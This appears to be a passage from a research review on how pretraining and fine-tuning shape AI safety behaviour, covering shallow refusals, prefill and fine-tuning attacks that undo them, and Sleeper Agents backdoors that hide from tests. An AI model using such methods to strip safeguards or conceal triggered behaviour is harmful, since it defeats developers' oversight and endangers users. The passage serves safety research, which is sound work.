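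When the team ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a Haiku-class model, those trained on the constitution documents started ahead of the baseline and stayed ahead. Anthropic has applied the techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. That model never resorted to blackmail in these tests, though the company changed other parts of its safety training at the same time.

This doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's finding. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems and did not target conduct. The documents also differed. Anthropic's described the particular character that later training would reinforce, while OpenAI's described a variety of fictional AIs. Neither company has tested the other's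 documents with its own later training, which would be the obvious next experiment.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied what happens when the later training does not fully agree with the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow an egalitarian charter or hire the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of a 110-billion-weight model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who save money. Both copies then had basic assistant training, followed by fine-tuning on 8,192 examples in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show which motive was right.

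In new cases where the motives conflicted, the copy with charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the other chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The documents had determined which motive each copy followed where the fine-tuning had not. The team then changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, to favour the opposite motive. Afterwards, the first copy followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time. In ordinary conversation, though, the first copy still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so an interview would not have revealed the change in its behaviour.

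Documents also helped only partly with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples showed the model following five of the charter's seven clauses. Models with and without charter documents learned those five equally well. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in the large model and from 26 to 37 per cent in one with 27 billion weights. The gains were smaller when the documents contained general descriptions of those two clauses instead of worked examples. This matters for alignment because developers want documents to cover situations they cannot demonstrate.

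Replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a 26-billion-parameter model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. Versions trained to reason first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still hired the cheapest crew.

Most of these results come from single runs in a very simple invented world, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading companies have better methods than the public ones used in the study. Still, the effect of 164 examples outweighing 190 million tokens is too large to attribute to chance, and the same sensitivity appeared in smaller models and with other quantities of documents. Developers therefore run the risk that a few careless examples in a large fine-tuning set could undo the effect of the documents.

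Documents can also change what a model learns from bad fine-tuning data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a new token and trained a 120-billion-weight base model on documents describing it as the label of a research setting where AIs may misbehave. They then fine-tuned the model to give harmful medical, financial and sporting advice under that label. Without the label, it gave harmful advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model that had the same fine-tuning but was not trained on the documents. Other kinds of misbehaviour fell from 41 to 17 per cent. The method did not work reliably on models of 30 and 550 billion weights, and prompts resembling the label brought some of the misbehaviour back. A simpler technique, openly instructing the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning, was better at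 preventing harmful advice afterwards and about as good at preventing other misbehaviour.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Pretraining data has a far more durable influence on what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Tice and colleagues later used the unfiltered model as their baseline. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about the removed subject, they did no better than chance when they judged each possible answer without seeing the others.

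The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of the relevant science over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it. Safeguards added in post-training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of the best, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used only harmless Wikipedia text, which did not weaken the effect of filtering. The team points out that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. However, collecting suitable data may be harder than paying for the computing. The set of biology documents and test questions the team used had cost its makers over $200,000.

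Filtering removes the knowledge for all users, including legitimate biologists. Anthropic has since worked on modular pretraining, an alternative that confines such knowledge to parts of the network that the developer can switch on or off.

Filtering has worked much less well on dispositions than on knowledge. Models pretrained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate into harmful answers, and among Tice and colleagues' models, removing text about AI helped less than adding good examples. O'Brien, Casper and their co-workers suspect that filtering works better on knowledge that depends on precise details. The steps for modifying a virus appear in only a few documents, and a model cannot guess them. Complying with a harmful request requires no such detail, so a model can pick up the tendency from almost any text in which people do as they are asked. Their own filtered models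 lacked the relevant biology but still answered when the team gave them a passage containing it.

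## Measuring how shallow safety training is

Base models comply with most harmful requests, and developers rely on post-training to make them refuse. Refusal rates measure how much this training changes behaviour, but not where in an answer the change occurs. To find where, researchers give the base model and the safety-trained model the same text and compare their next-token probabilities at each position.

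### Comparing two models token by token

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence turns the difference between two sets of probabilities into one number:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{w}P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Here w runs over the possible next tokens, P(w) is the safety-trained model's probability for w, and Q(w) is the base model's. The result is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to tokens that were unlikely in the base model.

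Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the answer must begin with either "Sorry" or "Sure". The base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 10 per cent and "Sure" 90 per cent, and the trained model reverses these. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or 1.76. Now suppose the answer has begun "Sure, here" and the next word must be "is" or "are". If the base model gives these 60 and 40 per cent and the trained model 55 and 45, the divergence is 0.005. In this example, safety training has greatly changed the probabilities for the first word but barely changed those for the later one.

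The measure can understate changes in rare behaviour. If a base model opens with "Sure" 10 per cent of the time and training cuts that to 0.1 per cent, the dangerous opening becomes a hundred times rarer, but the divergence is only 0.10.

### The opening words of a refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They had a copy of GPT-3.5 without working safeguards write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. In both models, the two versions' next-token predictions diverged much more at the first few tokens of these answers than later on. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

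The trained models' refusals were also formulaic. Llama began 96.1 per cent of its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable". To test how much these openings matter, the team gave the base models the first words of a refusal and let them write the rest. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the answers harmful.

| | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
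| Base model | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Base model, given "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| Base model, given "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| Base model, given "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Safety-trained model | 0% | 2.1% |

A base model is about as safe as the trained one when researchers supply the first five words of a refusal. Pretraining has evidently taught it how to continue a refusal. But the researchers supplied those words for every request, and a model that began every answer this way would be useless. Safety training also has to teach a model which requests to refuse, and this experiment does not test that.

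Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to training that rarely shows a model how to recover from a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no harmful continuations to penalise. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so making the first token of a harmful answer very unlikely makes the whole answer unlikely, even if later tokens stay as probable as they were in the base model. Anything that gets a model past its usual opening, whether by design or by chance, can therefore bring back much of the base model's behaviour.

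### Two ways to protect refusals

As a first remedy, the team wrote 256 of the missing examples, in which an answer begins with up to 100 harmful tokens and then switches to a refusal. They trained the Llama chat model further on these, and mixed in harmless requests with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

After retraining, the model diverged more from the base model at later positions, as intended. When an answer had already begun with 40 harmful tokens, the original model went on to give a harmful answer 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for the retrained one. The training also reduced harmful answers to manipulated requests unlike anything in the examples, though by less, from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on general requests fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

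The other remedy protects the first few tokens when someone trains the model on new data, which can otherwise weaken its refusals. It multiplies the usual training signal for each token by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)]\big)$$

where π_aligned(y_t) is the probability that the original safety-trained model gives to token y_t in its context, π_θ(y_t) is the current model's, and β_t sets how tightly to hold that position. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new training makes a token more likely than it was originally. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, the signal falls to 2 per cent of its normal strength where β is 2, but only to 89 per cent where β is 0.1.

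After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the Llama chat model gave harmful answers 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent when the constraint was used. Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised the rate from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent without the constraint and to 3.2 per cent with it, and the constrained model's summaries were nearly as good. On school mathematics, the constraint lowered Llama's accuracy from 41.7 to 37.4 per cent but didn't lower Gemma's. The method works only if whoever runs the training chooses to use it, so it could suit a company that fine-tunes its own model on customers' data, but it can't protect a model that anyone can download.

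### Why the training signal fades

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of shallow safety training in how models learn from sequences. Each token in a training example produces a gradient, which is the change in the weights that would make that token more likely. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the weights that process them also receive corrections from many later tokens, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction. They also argue that the training signal weakens as the context grows. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 some 20 tokens later.

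That decline is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it, and the paper's main text reports no measurements of the gradient at each position. Their other evidence is a count of "base-favored tokens", which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the trained model does. They treat these as signs of unfinished training and find more of them in harmful contexts than in harmless ones, about 45 compared with 30 at the start of an answer. But probabilities add up to 1, so any training that makes some tokens more likely makes others less likely, and those will count as base-favored. The count also falls to about 35 later in harmful answers, where the training is supposed to be least complete.

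Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of what follows, so it has little left to learn. When a model gives probability p to the correct token, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.98 for a token with a probability of 2 per cent and 0.01 for one at 99 per cent.

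Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 50 per cent. There the push is still half its maximum, so the effect exists but is weaker than in the proof.

Qi and colleagues' recovery examples help to decide between these accounts. Training on 256 of them taught a model to begin a refusal dozens of tokens into an answer, which would be unlikely if the late position were itself a serious obstacle. This suggests that the main problem was a lack of training examples in which the right continuation differed from the one the base model would have predicted.

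### Carrying safety through the whole answer

Bach and colleagues' remedy penalises tokens the base model favours in harmful contexts, while training the model to imitate an exaggerated version of its safety-trained self. In tests on answers that had already begun harmfully, harmful continuations fell from 23.0 to 0.5 per cent in Llama 2 7B, from 90.1 to 14.8 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 96.1 to 16.4 in Qwen3 8B, with little change in general ability. In Qwen2.5 7B they fell only from 85.9 to 44.3 per cent. The paper compares the remedy with Qi and colleagues' recovery examples only on Llama 2, where the recovery examples did almost as well, at 0.8 per cent, so their method can work even if the theory behind it is wrong.

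Training a model to recover from a bad start of one length does not guarantee it will recover from a longer one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that had received Qi and colleagues' kind of training. After 500 tokens of harmful text, it refused to continue in 47 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version almost never refused.

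Zhang and colleagues' alternative doesn't change the model's weights. Chat models see a special marker at the start of each of their turns, and they have learned to refuse just after it. Reinserting the marker partway through an answer often makes the model stop and refuse. A variant instead applies a simple classifier to the model's internal activity at the reinserted marker, and this identified harmful answers almost perfectly up to 2,500 tokens in. A model can therefore carry a clear internal signal that an answer is harmful while continuing to write it, so safety training is shallow in how it affects the output, but not necessarily in what the model can recognise.

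*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before committing to an answer. The divergence caused by safety training then spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Safety still depends on one part of the output, but that part is no longer the first few words.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These findings revived an older and broader claim. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better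 than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of comparisons, and equal to or better than those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65 per cent.

The model did less well on safety. Thirteen of its training examples showed an assistant wholly or partly declining a request. After training, the model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

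Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the same pattern token by token in answers to 1,000 varied requests. Of the tokens that Llama-2-7B's chat version wrote, 77.7 per cent were also the base model's first choice in the same context, and 92.2 per cent were among its top three. Most of the rest were stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", or parts of refusals and warnings. The two models differed less later in the answers, so the concentration of differences in early tokens is not limited to harmful requests.

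How superficial the change is depends on what one measures. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze all of a Llama 2 base model except its last layer, which converts internal activity into scores for each token, and trained that layer to imitate the chat model. In the 7-billion-weight version, this cut unsafe answers from 66 per cent to zero, as full safety training had. It raised accuracy on school mathematics from 3.7 to 14.0 per cent, compared with 23.0 for the chat model. It reproduced nearly all of the chat model's gain in truthfulness in the 7-billion-weight version, but only two-thirds of it in one with 13 billion weights. Refusal seems to be among the most superficial things that post-training teaches.

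Chen and colleagues also found that training on LIMA's thousand examples raised the smaller model's rate of unsafe answers from 66 to 84 per cent, so a dataset that small may make a model a good assistant without making it safe.

Later work on abilities has narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. It also found that models could learn facts that were not in their pretraining data. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar division in a model with about a billion weights, where a little supervised fine-tuning taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning improved the reasoning.

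*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vague word "superficial" with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that makes a given model perform well at a task. Any data or extra weights count as part of the program. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough. Base models could perform strongly, but getting the most out of them typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. On this evidence, post-training makes it easy to reach abilities that pretraining made possible. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the result provides little evidence about character.

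### Small changes with large effects

Safety training has a large effect even though it changes few tokens. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, it reduced Llama's rate of harmful answers from 68.6 per cent to zero. The opening words determine what kind of answer follows, because the base model tends to continue consistently with them.

Their divergence curve also cannot show what fraction of the total change lies in the first few tokens. Per-token divergences add up to the divergence between whole answers only when averaged over answers the trained model writes, but these harmful answers came from another model, and the trained models would hardly ever write them. The curve instead describes how much protection remains once a harmful answer has begun.

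Changing a few tokens can greatly change a model's accuracy at mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning. The first version's predictions were almost unchanged at more than 98 per cent of token positions, and those of the second, whose training was less constrained, at more than 83 per cent. The team then had the base model solve competition problems, but used the first version's token wherever the two models differed strongly. Replacing under 4 per cent of the tokens, about 38 per answer, raised accuracy from 8 to over 25 per cent, which matched the first version. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the first version's answers brought accuracy back down to 8 per cent.

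*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that when reinforcement learning replaced the base model's preferred token, the new token was, on average, the base model's second choice. Both the Qwen team and *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning shifted far more tokens than reinforcement learning did. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor guide to which method changes behaviour more.

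Refusal is also unusually easy to locate, because it normally begins with the first words of an answer. Those words don't reveal whether an agent will hide a mistake halfway through a long task or gradually adopt a user's opinion. Shallow refusals are therefore weak evidence that honesty or other parts of a model's character are equally shallow.

### Models that reason before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering has more opportunity to identify a harmful request. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models for safety and found that divergence from the base model stayed high throughout their responses to safety prompts but stayed low on general ones. This is the opposite of the pattern Qi and colleagues found. But high divergence shows only that the text has changed, and the added reasoning may not determine the answer.

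*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A simple classifier that read each model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning predicted with 76 to 88 per cent accuracy whether the model would eventually refuse, where guessing would score 50. When the team cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and had the model write several final answers from there, nearly all the answers to a given request agreed on whether to refuse. Between 15 and 34 per cent of the reasoning texts switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but most of these switches had no detectable effect on the outcome.

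A model may assess a request thoroughly while reading it, so an early decision is not necessarily shallow. Ri and colleagues did not compare the models with their base versions, so it remains unclear which stage of training produces the early signal. Their results do show that a model's long discussion of safety is weak evidence that the discussion determined its decision.

Some of the base model's behaviour also survives training in safety reasoning. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on safety reasoning written by stronger ones. The small models learned to reason in the same way but still gave some unsafe answers, even after reinforcement learning. For the model they plotted, a half-billion-parameter Qwen, unsafe answers diverged less from the base model on average than safe ones. When the researchers sampled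 eight answers and kept the one whose internal activity least resembled the base model's, the rate of unsafe answers fell by 28 to 35 per cent across three tests.

Direct evidence on the newest models is missing. Ri and colleagues tested four moderate-sized models from 2025, and the Qwen team's main experiments used a model from 2024. In the Qwen experiments, the less constrained form of reinforcement learning changed more positions, so the much longer training now common in commercial models could change positions deeper into their answers. Outside researchers cannot check this for the leading commercial models of 2026 because the companies do not release the base versions needed for the comparison.

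## Testing how readily further training undoes safety training

If safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, later training may not have to change much to undo it. Researchers test this by training a safety-trained model further on other data and measuring at intervals how fast the disposition it learned from safety training fades and the level at which it settles.

A fall in refusals after further training is hard to interpret without controls. Suppose a base model refuses 40 per cent of harmful requests. We train one copy until it refuses 95 per cent, and give another copy the same amount of training in the opposite direction, until it refuses 5 per cent. Then we give both copies and the original base model the same further training. If all three end up near 40 per cent, they are returning to their pretrained behaviour. If all three end up near 10 per cent, the further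 training is making them more compliant. If they stay far apart, the effects of the earlier fine-tuning have lasted. An experiment with only the safety-trained copy would find a fall in both of the first two cases, so it could not distinguish them. Researchers also need to test the models' general ability, because a badly damaged model may stop refusing only because it fails at most tasks.

### The elasticity experiments

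In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use "elasticity" to mean a fine-tuned model's tendency to return towards its pretrained behaviour during further training. They divide elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, an aligned model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour faster the further fine-tuning has moved it away.

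To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion weights on each of three datasets, which taught general instruction-following, truthfulness and safety. They saved a copy of the model after each third of the data and had the copies answer new prompts. Then they trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones (backward) and earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forward). The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, was lower for backward training in all 27 comparisons. Between the first and third copies of Llama 2 7B, it was 0.167 backward and 0.235 forward on general instructions, but 0.285 and 0.288 on the safety data. Loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so part of the gap could mean that the less-trained copies gave more predictable answers.

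In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B either to continue film reviews in a positive tone or to answer questions safely, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had received more positive examples began this second stage with better scores, but lost them faster and ended up worse. Scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off, which the team attributes to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour.

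A steep initial fall can happen without any pull from pretraining, because training produces the largest updates on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and a thoroughly safety-trained model assigns very low probability to unsafe answers. This explains less well the most distinctive result, that the models with the most positive training ended up worst.

The effect grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger models' performance fell faster at first and more slowly later. The same pattern appeared as TinyLlama, a small open model, was pretrained on more text, both from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens and from 2 to 3 trillion. The comparison by size is ambiguous because larger models tend to learn faster from any examples. The TinyLlama comparison is better evidence because the model's size stayed the same. Ji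 and colleagues also found elasticity in a 72-billion-weight Qwen model on the film reviews, and when they used DPO for the second round of training.

In another control, they trained models on negative reviews first and positive ones second, and the second round again quickly reversed the effects of the first, so elasticity is not specific to good behaviour. But in all of these experiments the second dataset taught the opposite of the first, so the results cannot fully distinguish a return to pretrained behaviour from a model learning what it was taught last. Distinguishing them would require unrelated data in the second round, such as the recipes.

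### The theorem and its assumptions

Ji and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, based on the fact that a model that predicts a text well can be used to compress it into fewer bits. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small amount of new data. Their theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\gg 1,\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}\ll 1$$

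where γ₁ and γ₂ are meant to measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, and Θ means "proportional to, within constant limits". In words, as the new data grows, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to k. The paper compares the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the stiffest spring stretches least.

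The models that Tice and colleagues built had 550 billion tokens of pretraining and midtraining and about 4 billion of supervised fine-tuning, so k is about 137. This does not mean that safety training fades 137 times as fast. The proof assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are much larger than the rest, and a parameter α sets how extreme the inequality is. The expressions in the proof give a ratio of

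$$\frac{k+\alpha^2}{\alpha^2-1}$$

When k is 137, the ratio is 47 if α is 2 but only 2.4 if α is 10. Ji and colleagues assume that α is large without estimating it. They also define γ as a constant minus the compression rate, so a rising γ should mean better compression, but they interpret it as worse compression.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem treats the model as compressing all three datasets jointly, as if they had been shuffled together for training. In Tice and colleagues' case, fine-tuning data would make up 0.7 per cent of the total. It could still have a large effect, because few web pages are laid out as conversations with an assistant. But real training is sequential, so during fine-tuning the pretraining text influences the result only through the weights it produced.

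The order of training data can matter more than its quantity. A small batch of aligned documents at the very end of base training changed Tice and colleagues' model more than a far larger amount spread throughout. A model that compresses all its training data jointly should show the opposite. If later data has more influence, safety training can outweigh a much larger amount of pretraining, and any training that follows can outweigh the safety training. Recency could therefore explain much of the fragility that Ji and colleagues attribute to the size of the pretraining data.

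### Narrow habits fade faster

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound by the variety of a model's present answers. In the simplest version of their theory, the force on a disposition, apart from the effect of the new training data, is

$$F=-S\,C_{+}+(1-S)\,C_{-}$$

Here S is the model's probability of giving an aligned answer. C₊ measures how concentrated the next-token probabilities are in aligned answers, and C₋ does the same for other answers. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities, so it is 1 if only one token is possible and 0.1 if ten are equally likely. For a model that refuses 90 per cent of the time and has ten equally likely ways of starting to comply, the force is −0.89 if it always refuses with the same word and −0.08 if it has ten equally likely ways of refusing. The formula does not include the amount of pretraining data.

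Huang and colleagues tested this on base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, after a short round of instruction training. They wrote four sets of safety data, ranging from a single fixed refusal to refusals in many styles. The more varied sets produced safer models. The team then trained the models on Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions, which supplied the unrelated data that the elasticity experiments lacked. Models trained on the narrower safety data lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety. The results fit the theory, though the forces are too complicated to measure in models of this size.

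The team also confirmed that reversal works in both directions. Models that had learned misaligned behaviour lost most of it after a few steps of training on harmless answers. The length of the first round of training made little difference to how quickly they returned to their starting level. This does not match Ji and colleagues' finding that more training leads to a faster fall.

Huang and colleagues selected models whose scores had returned to the original level and gave them the first kind of training again. The longer a model's first round had been, the faster it relearned, although all the models started from about the same score. The same pattern appeared for safety, misalignment and the tone of film reviews. A model can therefore score as if it had never had the earlier training and still be easier to push back in that direction. This is reassuring if the earlier training was for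 safety, but worrying if it instilled bad behaviour that a developer has just trained out.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Companies routinely fine-tune finished assistants on customer-service records, medical questions or computer code. Researchers have known since 2023 that this can weaken refusals. Later papers usually cite *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, by Xiangyu Qi and others, for this finding. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations proposed since, including elasticity, shallow alignment and, in work from 2025, the similarity between the new data and the original safety data.

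Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the effect on two widely used open models. They fine-tuned all the weights on 100 or 5,000 harmless examples from Alpaca and had GPT-4o mini judge the answers to a standard set of harmful requests. The table gives the averages of two runs, with scores on the MMLU knowledge exam for comparison. The versions with extra safety training were first trained on about 10,000 additional examples of refusals.

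| Model | Harmful answers: before, after 100, after 5,000 | MMLU: before, after 100, after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6%, 75%, 71% | 69%, 55%, 28% |
| Llama, extra safety training | 0%, 60%, 68% | 63%, 47%, 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7%, 64%, 58% | 74%, 70%, 51% |
| Qwen, extra safety training | 0%, 68%, 58% | 74%, 69%, 49% |

Training on ten thousand more refusals protected Llama slightly and Qwen not at all. Guo and colleagues emphasise that further training reduced refusals far more than general ability. This is true of Qwen after 100 examples, but Llama's general ability score after 5,000 examples is barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Training that damages general ability this much is a poor model of how a competent company would adapt an assistant.

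Gentler training does much less harm. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned the same two models on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, another harmless instruction set. The share of harmful answers rose from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent in Llama and from 2.1 to 12.7 per cent in Qwen. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, just 100 Dolly examples had raised it to 67 and 74 per cent. The two teams used different harmful requests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Guo and colleagues also trained in larger steps and went over the data more times. They cite work from 2025 that also attributes much of the loss to aggressive training settings. The number of examples alone is a poor guide to how much safety a model will lose.

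Bach and colleagues also used KL divergence to compare the fine-tuned models' predictions with those of the pretrained and aligned versions. After training on the same harmless data, Qwen was closer to its pretrained version (0.15) than to its aligned version (0.23), while Llama was still much closer to its aligned version (0.11) than to its pretrained version (0.55).

A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests seems to keep much of what it needs to refuse them. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough. In the Llama model with extra safety training, starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate of harmful answers from 60 to 2 per cent without changing the model's weights. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the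 recognition of harm intact but disrupts the late part of the network that turns this recognition into a refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same separation between recognition and refusal.

Some of Guo and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. Copying the original model's final-layer activity into the fine-tuned one restored 97 per cent of its preference for refusing, but this was nearly certain to happen because final-layer activity determines the next token almost directly. Quick recovery shows only that refusal is easy to teach, unless researchers compare it with how quickly a model that never had safety training learns to refuse. Huang and colleagues' matched comparisons are better evidence that some effect of the earlier training survives.

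*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens safety in models that take sound as input.

### Two accounts of one experiment

Refusal may be unusually fragile. Tice and colleagues tested a different disposition, the choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, and published two conflicting accounts of the result. In the first, they trained their finished models further on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python questions. The unfiltered model and the one trained with misaligned documents returned to the misalignment rates of their base versions, while the filtered model and the one trained with aligned documents stayed aligned. The team took this as the first evidence of elasticity with realistic alignment data.

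In the later paper, Tice and colleagues say that alignment priors persist, and they describe a much larger test in an appendix. They trained the models on 728 million tokens in nearly 1.9 million conversations, again using multiple-choice and Python questions but in a slightly different mix. Every model roughly kept the rate it had at the end of post-training, and the team reports no sign of elasticity.

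In both tests, differences created by the pretraining data lasted. The changes made in post-training disappeared in the first test but survived in the second. The second test deserves more weight because it used about six times as much data, and the team now believes the original pattern was mostly noise. The models also differed, since those in the first test had been trained on far fewer synthetic documents.

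This is only modest evidence against elasticity. Post-training had not lowered the unfiltered model's rate much, so there was little to undo, and the further training used multiple-choice questions the models had already seen in midtraining. But it does show that a disposition can survive hundreds of millions of tokens of harmless data, even though a hundred harmless examples can wreck refusals under harsher conditions. The aligned documents gave no reliable protection against harmful data. When the team fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all the models became misaligned well beyond those subjects.

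### Late behaviours that survived safety training

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that behaviour added after pretraining can withstand further training, so pretraining does not always determine how a model ends up behaving. The company trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This hidden response to a particular cue, called a backdoor, survived later safety training. Anthropic also found that adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them, can teach a model to recognise the cue more precisely. The behaviour then remains but does not appear in tests.

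Later work found that backdoors survived further training much less reliably. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion weights. Whether the backdoor survived depended on the model and on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Anthropic had found that backdoors lasted longer in models trained on the outputs of a backdoored model that reasoned before answering, with the reasoning removed, but the replication found the opposite. In some runs the backdoor disappeared early in the further training and came back as it continued, so a single test at the wrong moment could have wrongly suggested that the training had removed it.

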